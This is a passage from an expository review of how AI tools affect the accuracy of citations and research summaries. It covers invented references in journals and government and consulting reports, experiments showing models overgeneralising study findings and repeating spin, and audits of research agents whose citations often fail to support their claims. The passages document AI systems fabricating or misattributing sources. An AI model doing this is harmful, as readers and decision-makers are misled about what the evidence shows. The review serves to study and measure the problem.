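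Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and got a much higher estimate. They extracted 111 million references from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review), then searched for the titles in large databases and Google Scholar. Such a search always misses some real references, perhaps because the source is obscure or the software misread the title. To avoid counting these as invented, Zhao and colleagues measured how often searches failed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and counted only the later excess. Their method can't identify which references are fake.

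In August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued after their trend data ended in August. Topaz and colleagues' figures for late 2025 imply a rate of about 0.013% of the references they checked, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central. The missing identifiers probably explain much of the gap, so 4,046 is best read as a minimum.

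Journals caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) states that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit.

In a commentary published with the letter, two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract a paper if its conclusions depended on the invented references, and correct it if they were incidental. His rule is more reasonable for a sound trial, since an invented reference in the introduction doesn't affect the results, but it is harder to defend for a review, where the references are the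 evidence.

### Why AI is the likely cause

Topaz and colleagues could not see how any of the papers were written, but they infer that AI was involved because the rate was flat throughout 2023 and rose steeply from mid-2024. They explain that language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. They also mention paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive includes.

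The publication delay doesn't fully explain the timing. A delay of two hundred days after ChatGPT's release would put the rise in June 2023, a year before it happened. Preprints appear without that delay, yet Zhao and colleagues also found the steepest increase in preprints from mid-2024. They suggest a better explanation, that people first used AI to improve their prose and only later, when the tools could search, to find references.

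As more direct evidence, Zhao and colleagues also found that papers with more signs of AI-assisted wording had more unmatched references, and that fields with more AI-assisted writing had higher rates of them (a correlation of 0.44). This isn't proof either, because hurried authors might be more likely both to use AI and to neglect their references. But a hurried author without AI would have little reason to invent a title, and the rate was stable for years before these tools existed. AI is very probably the main cause of the rise, though nobody can show this for a particular reference.

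How people ask for references may matter a lot. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found that none gave a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for one. Topaz told CBS News that the trouble arises when an author writes a statement of fact and then asks AI for a citation. Long before AI, people looked for sources to support claims they had already written, but they had to pick works that existed.

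### How three reports were caught

Outside academic journals, three prominent reports with bad references came to light in three different ways.

A US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. Reporters at the news site NOTUS looked up the report's references, of which there were more than 500, and contacted researchers named in them. Seven of the studies did not seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of one on adolescent anxiety, said she had not written it. *The Washington Post* then found web addresses in the references containing "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools.

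NOTUS also found real studies that the commission had misreported. The commission cited a review as evidence that psychotherapy works better than drugs for children, but one of the review's authors said they had not looked at psychotherapy. It also presented a study of college students as a study of children. The first is a major error and the second is an overgeneralisation, and looking up the titles would not have revealed either. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version, and the health department said the substance had not changed.

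In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on an automated system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. It had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the work. Christopher Rudge, a specialist in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. The Associated Press reported that he found about 20 errors in total, including an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government said the report's recommendations still stood.

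GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, found the third case with its own product. Its investigators used an automated search to find reports with suspect references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines one of them, a report on customer service and AI agents that the accounting firm KPMG published in October 2025. According to GPTZero's count, quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern, five of the report's 45 references were accurate, 28 pointed to real sources but had reworded titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

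GPTZero profits from this kind of finding, but part of it can be checked without its software. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*, KPMG wrote that the bank UBS used AI agents in investment advice and risk management, which UBS called "factually incorrect". KPMG also wrote that the airline Emirates had a chatbot named Sara that could change passengers' flights, but GPTZero says Sara was a mobile assistant that could not. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI tool for examples of AI agents and the tool supplied them whether or not they fitted.

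KPMG removed the report from its websites and began investigating how it came to be published, according to ThreatCluster's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report Amid Hallucination Claims* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed, but the report's statement about UBS would be just as wrong if a person had made it up.

### Why a real reference proves little

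In all three reports, correcting the references was easier than correcting the claims. Rudge told *The Guardian* that Deloitte's new version often replaced an invented reference with several real ones. He took this to mean that the original claim was not based on any particular source. He is probably right, since a writer who had drawn the claim from a real study would have cited that study in the correction.

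An existence check would pass the new version. It would also pass most unsupported claims in ordinary papers, because real references that don't support the text are far more common than invented ones. Zhao and colleagues' higher estimate is that about 0.27% of references in biomedical papers were invented in August 2025. Major errors affected 8.0% of quotations in Baethge and Jergas's audits, about 30 times the rate. The two rates have different denominators and come from different years, but correcting for that would still leave a large difference. Zhao and colleagues call invented titles the most detectable form of the problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

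An invented reference is a warning about the rest of the list, because whoever failed to open that source may not have opened others. Zhao and colleagues also found that the real references in papers with invented ones favoured more productive and more cited authors than the references in similar papers did. If AI tools suggested many of those references, they may be adding to a selection problem that Urlings and colleagues found in the bisphenol A literature, a preference for citing well-known authors.

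A source can also exist and say what the writer claims but still be worthless. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies 17 systematic reviews that each cited articles from paper mills at least three times. The US government cited one of these reviews in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancers to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. Confirming that the review existed and appeared in a real journal would not have revealed that it cited paper mill articles.

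News coverage of the Lancet audit contains several errors that a search for missing titles would not catch. Retraction Watch gave the number of fabricated references as 4,406 instead of 4,046, a minor error. CBS News wrote that more than 4,000 papers contained fabricated references, but gave the correct figure, nearly 3,000, further down. CIDRAP called the research letter a systematic review, which makes it sound like a different and more thorough kind of evidence. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* states that 40 of KPMG's 45 citation titles were fake. A reader could easily take that to mean that 40 sources don't exist, but GPTZero had traced 28 of them to real ones.

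## Controlled experiments on AI summaries of single studies

In a controlled experiment, a researcher gives a language model one paper, asks for a summary, and compares the two texts. The model doesn't have to search for sources and can't confuse the paper with another one it was given, so every change is visible. Auditors who find a misreported source in a published paper usually can't tell whether the author misread the source, copied the claim from another paper or accepted it from a chatbot. An experimenter can also vary one thing at a time, such as the model, the wording of the request or the wording of the paper.

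With only one source, there are no other studies to leave out. These experiments therefore measure faithfulness and reveal nothing about selectivity between studies.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) covers 4,900 summaries by ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some also summarised 100 full articles about clinical studies.

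Coders called a text's conclusions "generalised" if at least one statement of its results was a generic, used the present tense, or recommended action. A *generic* is a claim about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective", which leaves unclear whether it means some parents or all of them. Tense matters because "the drug reduced pain" describes the patients in a trial, while "the drug reduces pain" seems to apply to anyone. A text recommended action if, for example, it turned a finding that patients benefited from a therapy into advice to use it. A summary overgeneralised if it had a generalised conclusion and the original text did not. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true.

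One of their examples involves a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The researchers concluded that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control in youths" with the disease. The summary omits the dose, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also adds the word "safe", although the original conclusion was only about whether the drug worked.

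The table shows how many of 100 texts had generalised conclusions when the models summarised the medical abstracts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee chose the first four models in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
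| The original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had generalised conclusions, so only the other 80 could be overgeneralised. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised 71 of those 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralised 14.

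The medical abstracts are the more informative half of the sample because 88 of the 100 science journal abstracts were already generalised, so the models could hardly make them broader. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of authors' claims and reported that it also varies by field, with the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in formal sciences such as mathematics.

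Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse. That is true of LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. They recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. This is weak reassurance, since Claude's count rose over three versions from 19 to 31 to 40, which is twice the abstracts' count.

### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt made generalised conclusions more common for every model tested with it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Another prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no clear difference.

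Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Length could be a simpler explanation. A request for accuracy may produce longer summaries, which have more room for a generalised statement, and one such statement is enough to count against a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee's statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

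A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its output is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chatbots don't let ordinary users change it.

### Whether a summary has to generalise

A summary must be shorter than its source, and one for lay readers must also be simpler, so summaries have to omit some qualifiers. Matt Grawitch also objects, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that readers expect a summary to interpret the findings, and that scientists generalise freely in the discussion sections of their own papers. Comparing summaries with abstracts, which authors write cautiously, therefore counts some reasonable inferences as errors.

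Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 clinical articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts describe new research for clinicians. The experts also had to shorten whole articles, but their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions, so doing this doesn't force a writer to overgeneralise. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

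The human comparison covered 600 AI summaries and left out LLaMA and Claude, the worst and best performers on abstracts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* overgeneralised the result by reporting it as a finding about ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek in "an analysis of 4,900 summaries". It also described the odds ratio as "five times more likely", but a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of frequencies. For example, LLaMA 3.3's odds on the abstracts were 39 times those of the originals after adjustment, but it produced only about four and a half times as many generalised texts (89 compared with 20).

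The comparison is less informative about summaries for lay readers, because *Journal Watch* is written by experts for experts. People who write for the public also depart from their sources. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used an automated check on cancer research summaries and found rates of unsupported content of 40.6% in lay summaries by people and 9.6% in scientific summaries by language models. The two kinds of summary came from different datasets, and the human writers had probably added explanations for their readers, which differs from dropping caveats. To settle the question, researchers would need people and models to write lay summaries of the same articles.

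Grawitch's stronger objection is that the scoring can't separate exaggeration from harmless rewording. Peters and Chin-Yee's figures for the four older models support him. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries is identical to the number that changed from past to present tense. It seems that every summary that made this change was counted as overgeneralised, and no others were. One of their examples is a DeepSeek summary which states that weight-loss surgery "is associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers, where the researchers had written "was associated with". DeepSeek kept the patients, the comparison group and the cautious word "associated". The change would mislead few readers, but it counts as much as the sentence about dulaglutide.

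The scoring also has no category for turning an association into a cause, which is a more serious change. Researchers found that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense. Their rates are good evidence that models broaden the wording of findings, but they don't reliably show how often this would mislead someone.

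### Models released since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the rates in the table come from systems now several generations old. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably find the same faults, but he calls this anecdotal. He tested only Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and models may be especially unlikely to overgeneralise a paper about overgeneralisation.

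*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on a related task, answering questions about papers on microbes and cancer. The large models did better than the small ones: GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made two such errors and GPT-5 Nano made seven. By the rule of three, no errors in 75 answers is compatible with an error rate of up to 4%. However, a dropped qualifier would probably count as an omission rather than a distortion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted more than any other model. It is also easier to stick to what a paper says when answering specific questions about it than when summarizing it freely.

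### How people and models rate generic sentences

A model may favour generic sentences partly because it treats them as better supported than readers do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026, *Public Understanding of Science*) tested this with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Participants and models rated one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Each conclusion came in a generic version ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests".

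Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generic sentences 0.32 points lower on how broadly they applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. Both models exceeded laypeople's ratings by more on credibility, ChatGPT-5 by about one point and DeepSeek by 0.69 points.

Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of its runs, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek chose it in only 4%, so a model can rate generics highly without preferring to write them.

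The models rated isolated sentences, and nobody checked whether these ratings predict what the models write in summaries. High ratings can also be justified, because the evidence on statins goes far beyond any single trial, and DeepSeek often cited such evidence when explaining its ratings. The fifty runs of one model are also not independent of each other.

The study weakens the case for one of the remedies Peters and Chin-Yee suggested in 2025, that developers make their systems report results in the past tense. Laypeople took past-tense sentences to apply much more broadly than the two groups of researchers did, so readers may still take "reduced" in a summary to mean "reduces". A summary that said who the patients were and how long the trial lasted would be harder to misread.

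### When the abstract itself has spin

Peters and Chin-Yee judged each summary against what the paper's authors wrote. That standard fails if the authors exaggerated. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin in medical abstracts misleads language models and whether the models repeat it. It covered 22 models, all from early 2025 or before.

The experiment used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the authors had stressed the treatment's benefits. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin, at nearly the same length. In one trial, the hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), where 1 would mean no difference. The original authors called the treatment "at least as effective as" the one it was compared with, while the rewritten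 version called it "not more effective". Both descriptions fit the numbers, but the original sounds more favorable to the treatment.

Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the abstracts with spin 3.38 points higher than the rewritten versions. Human experts in an earlier study of the same abstracts rated them 0.71 points higher, and every model had a larger gap than the experts. Part of the models' gap may be a response to the reported results rather than to spin, because the rewriters also changed which secondary results appeared, but the experts had seen the same changes.

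The models could often recognise spin when asked. On average, they classified about 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified about 97% correctly, yet it still rated treatments 2.5 points higher when the abstract had spin.

Yun and colleagues then asked each model to explain the abstracts in language a ten-year-old could follow, and had three of the models rate the results. They rated the treatment's benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rating model, when the summary was of an abstract with spin. In one pair, about patients with brain tumours, both summaries reported that the treatment did not help people live longer. The summary of the abstract with spin ended with the statement that "it did help lower the risk of the tumors returning", and the other with the statement that the treatment was no better than observation "for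 most outcomes". No people rated these summaries, so the scores show only that the summaries kept enough spin to affect models' ratings, although experiments have found that spin sways human readers too.

The most successful remedy was to have the model first decide whether an abstract contained spin, then rate the treatment more sceptically if it did. This cut the average gap from 3.38 to 1.14, while telling the model the right answer cut it to 1.94. The remedy worked less well on a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. Yun and colleagues tested it only on the ratings, so it is unclear whether it would make the plain summaries fairer.

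If a trial's abstract is misleading and an AI summary repeats it faithfully, a reader who compares the two will find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the reader has to check whether the trial's main result was statistically significant.

### Wording cues for a reader

The examples in Peters and Chin-Yee's study suggest what to look for when comparing a summary with its source.

| Cue | In the abstract | In the AI summary |
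|---|---|---|
| Lost population | Patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis | Anyone having a hip or knee replaced |
| Lost dose or duration | Dulaglutide at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week for 26 weeks | Dulaglutide |
| Past tense turned into present | Coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of extra heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| Association turned into cause | Healthy factors were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Healthy choices lower the risk |
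| Finding turned into advice | Results "supporting the use of" a Mediterranean diet | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

The last two cues often appear together, because advice to change a habit implies that the habit causes the outcome. They deserve the most attention because a reader may act on them. The present tense means little by itself, but it is easy to spot without opening the source. When a present-tense claim doesn't mention the patients, dose or duration, that is a good reason to check the source.

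Using another model for this comparison is risky. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn research into policy briefs, found that leading models often rated overstated claims as fully supported because they missed the limits stated in the original paper. It may work better to request a summary that states who was studied, at what dose, for how long and compared with what. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test such a prompt, but a reader can at least check whether the summary includes all four details.

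## Audits of AI research agents in use

When a model summarises a single paper, a checker knows which text to compare the summary with. A research agent chooses its own sources, so a sentence in its report may rest on any of dozens of web pages, on several, or on none. Auditors collect reports written by commercial products or recent models and check the citations one by one, as others have done with medical articles. Language models do most of the reading, so one audit can cover tens of thousands of citations, but the results depend on how well those models judge.

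### How an audit takes a report apart

The auditor first splits the report into statements that can each be true or false. "The pill added 20 minutes of sleep and had few side effects" becomes two statements, because a source may support only one of them.

The next step is to pair each statement with its citations, which is hard because agents often put one citation at the end of a long passage. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instead use context, including earlier paragraphs and the source list, to decide which citations belong to a sentence. The first method is easier to repeat exactly, but when a citation belongs only to the last sentence, this method can count all the earlier sentences as errors.

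Software then opens each cited page and extracts the text, and a person or an LLM judge decides whether the text supports the statement. Suppose an agent writes four statements about the sleeping pill and lists three sources: the reports of trials A and B, and a review, C.

| Statement | Trial A | Trial B | Review C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients in trial A slept longer on the pill | Cited, supports | – | Supports, not cited |
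| 2. Trial B lasted 12 weeks | Cited, no support | Supports, not cited | – |
| 3. Trial B enrolled only women over 65 | – | Cited, supports | Supports, not cited |
| 4. The pill is not addictive | – | – | Cited, no support |

*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that support their statement. Two of the agent's four citations do, so its accuracy is 50%. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all supporting links that the report cites. The agent cited two of the five in the table, so its thoroughness is 40%.

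An agent can easily score well on either measure by sacrificing the other. If it cited all three sources after every statement, it would have perfect thoroughness but an accuracy of only 42% (5 of 12). With a single correct citation in the whole report, it would have perfect accuracy but a thoroughness of 20%.

Statement 4 is *unsupported* because none of the listed sources backs it. Statement 2 is only misattributed, since the report of trial B confirms it.

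As *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes, even a report with accurate citations can rest on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence.

### DeepTRACE

The definitions of accuracy and thoroughness come from Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, a preprint of a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They turned users' complaints from an earlier study into eight measures. Three describe the answer: whether it is one-sided, whether it is overconfident, and what share of its statements are relevant to the question. Three describe the sources: the share of listed sources that the agent never cites, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, and the share of sources that are necessary, meaning that the others could not support all the same statements without them. The other two are citation accuracy and thoroughness.

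(The score for necessary sources is only a rough guide. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues name an algorithm that solves a slightly different problem. In the sleeping pill table, trials A and B are enough to support every supportable statement, but the algorithm would return three.)

The audit tested nine systems on 303 questions: three AI search engines, GPT-5 with ordinary web search, and five products that do longer research. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were about debated issues. The table shows the results for GPT-5 with web search and the five longer research products as of 27 August 2025.

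| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
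| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

Longer research helped GPT-5 a great deal but did not help every product. You.com and Perplexity left 23–47% of statements unsupported in their ordinary search modes, far fewer than in their deep research modes.

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. GPT-5's deep research scores exactly 87.5% on three measures (relevant statements, necessary sources and thoroughness), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile. Its average report had about 30 statements and six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations supported their statements. Yet only 2.5% of its roughly seven relevant statements, far less than one per report, had support from any source. Both figures can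 be right if most of the accurate citations were for statements the judge considered irrelevant, or if averaging over very different reports distorted the totals.

GPT-5 acted as the judge and made about 80,000 decisions about whether statements were supported. Two people made 100 such decisions, and their answers had a correlation of 0.62 with GPT-5's. If half the statements were supported and GPT-5 favored neither answer, that correlation would mean agreement in about 81% of cases. If the people were right whenever they disagreed with GPT-5, a report with flawless citations would score only about 81%, and GPT-5's own score of 79.1% could be close to the highest the method can give.

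The software could not read the pages at about 15% of the web addresses, often because of a paywall. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded these sources, so a statement supported only by a paywalled source would probably count as unsupported. This would penalise an agent for citing journal articles instead of free web pages.

### Whether a one-sided answer is a fault

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call an answer one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against the view that the question implies. They call a one-sided answer overconfident if the judge also gives its tone the top confidence score, 5 out of 5. Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided but never overconfident by this definition.

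This definition of balance ignores what the evidence supports, so it doesn't measure selectivity. If the evidence is one-sided, a one-sided answer is correct. If all ten trials of the sleeping pill had been favourable, adding a doubtful objection for balance would have raised an agent's score but made its report worse. The definition is also very easy to meet, since thirty arguments for a policy and one against it count as balanced.

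The results are still informative because most of the questions probably have serious arguments on each side. They come from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of contested issues. The questions also presuppose an answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that lists only reasons why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has arguably done what the user asked, but it has not checked the premise.

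Copilot was one-sided 94.8% of the time and GPT-5's deep research 54.7%. All the systems received the same questions, so the state of the evidence can't explain the difference. Asking about the same debate from both directions is a better test, because the evidence can't wholly favour both sides. In an example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's deep research gave a one-sided answer in each direction.

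### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers asked three simpler questions about each citation: whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the statement, and whether it supports the statement's facts, numbers and dates. They had 14 models write reports with web search. After reviewing 50 to 100 of an LLM judge's decisions by hand, they used it to answer the second and third questions.

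The 11 closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually cited working links (94–100%) and relevant pages (81–96%), but those pages supported the stated facts less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who clicks on a citation and skims the page will therefore usually be satisfied, even when the page doesn't contain the fact. Newer models were not reliably better at citing pages that supported their facts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations.

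The sample may be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe. They report that models completed 83.3% or 96.7% of their tasks. No whole number of questions out of 130 gives either percentage, but 25 and 29 out of 30 do.

The fact check is also strict. A citation fails if the page contradicts the statement, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain. The relevance check used only 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words. If the fact check used the same extract, it would have failed many correct citations to long documents.

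### Why accuracy fell as agents searched more

Onweller and colleagues then limited how many tool calls (searches or page visits) two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
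| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They summarise this as a fall of about 42%, which is the average of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6 and describes neither model. They don't say how many citations each percentage is based on, but the starting values match 11 correct out of 14 and 4 out of 5. With 11 out of 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. GPT-5.4's fall to 16.7% is too large to be due only to a small sample, but its size is uncertain, and Claude's fall could be much smaller than it appears.

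They attribute the decline to information overload, arguing that a model is more likely to mix up facts as it collects more pages. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% at every tool-call limit, which suggests that the agents still found suitable pages but made errors when writing. But more than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 tool calls, when it had read relatively little, and it lost only about nine more points between 10 and 100. Gradual overload should have produced a steadier decline, like Claude's up to 50 calls.

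The kinds of statements in the reports may also have changed. After a hundred tool calls, an agent can include many specific numbers and dates, whereas after two it has little to report except the main points of a page or two. Specific details are easier to get wrong than main points, so a report's accuracy could fall even if the model handled any given fact as well as before.

The scoring could also cause part of the fall, because Onweller and colleagues score each citation separately. If an agent combines three trials in one sentence and cites all three, each source supports only part of the sentence, and the judge may reject all three citations. Agents that have read more will probably write more sentences like this.

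An agent may also have the right fact but cite the wrong page for it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found many statements with misplaced or missing citations in chatbot answers, which are shorter than research reports. They studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts to recent models. The citation next to a statement supported it in only 30–46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of statements were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15–20% had no support in anything the search found.

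These explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is misplaced citations, software could find the right page among those the agent has already opened. If the model is mixing up facts, it should read fewer pages or write from one at a time. Onweller and colleagues did not test the explanations separately. A study could do so by searching the agent's other pages for each unsupported fact, as Zhan and colleagues did, and by asking for the same set of facts at every search limit. Limiting an agent to two tool calls would be a poor remedy either way, because it could hardly cover a literature.

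### Real papers that don't support the claim

An agent answering a question about the safety of mRNA vaccines reported an efficacy of about 91% and gave a PubMed number as its source. The PubMed number is real, but it belongs to a study of eyes that doesn't mention vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) is a collection of 12,553 unsolved questions in biomedicine. Because the questions have no settled answers, a model can't do well by repeating a known answer and its usual source. Jeong checked 4,863 citations by three openly available models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Only 0.7% were to papers or trials that don't exist, but 15.9% of the rest did not support the claim they were cited for.

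The 15.9% rate came from using GLM-5.1 as the judge, while using Claude Opus 4.7 gave 10.6%. Both judged the citations from titles and abstracts alone, but a check of 149 citations against full texts gave 16.1%, so the missing text probably matters little. People without medical training found fewer errors than the LLM judges did, and agreed with them only weakly to moderately (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51). Jeong has not yet had experts check the results. The rate also varied widely among the models tested, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 gave only 97 real citations.

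Whether partial support counts makes an even bigger difference. Jeong counts a citation as wrong only if the paper supports no part of the claim. With GLM-5.1 as the judge, 37% of the citations had full support and 47% had partial support, so their accuracy could be 84% or 37% depending on the rule. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, about 61% had full support. Onweller and colleagues' lower scores may be due as much to their strict rule as to the models they tested.

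Jeong also had a language model write reference answers to some of the questions. Nearly all the citations in those answers were to real papers, but about 74% did not support the claims they were cited for. Anyone who grades agents by comparing them with AI-written answers should check those answers first.

### Dead links and invented links

A dead link may point to a page that has disappeared or to one that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell the two apart. They classed dead links with an archived copy as stale and those without one as invented.

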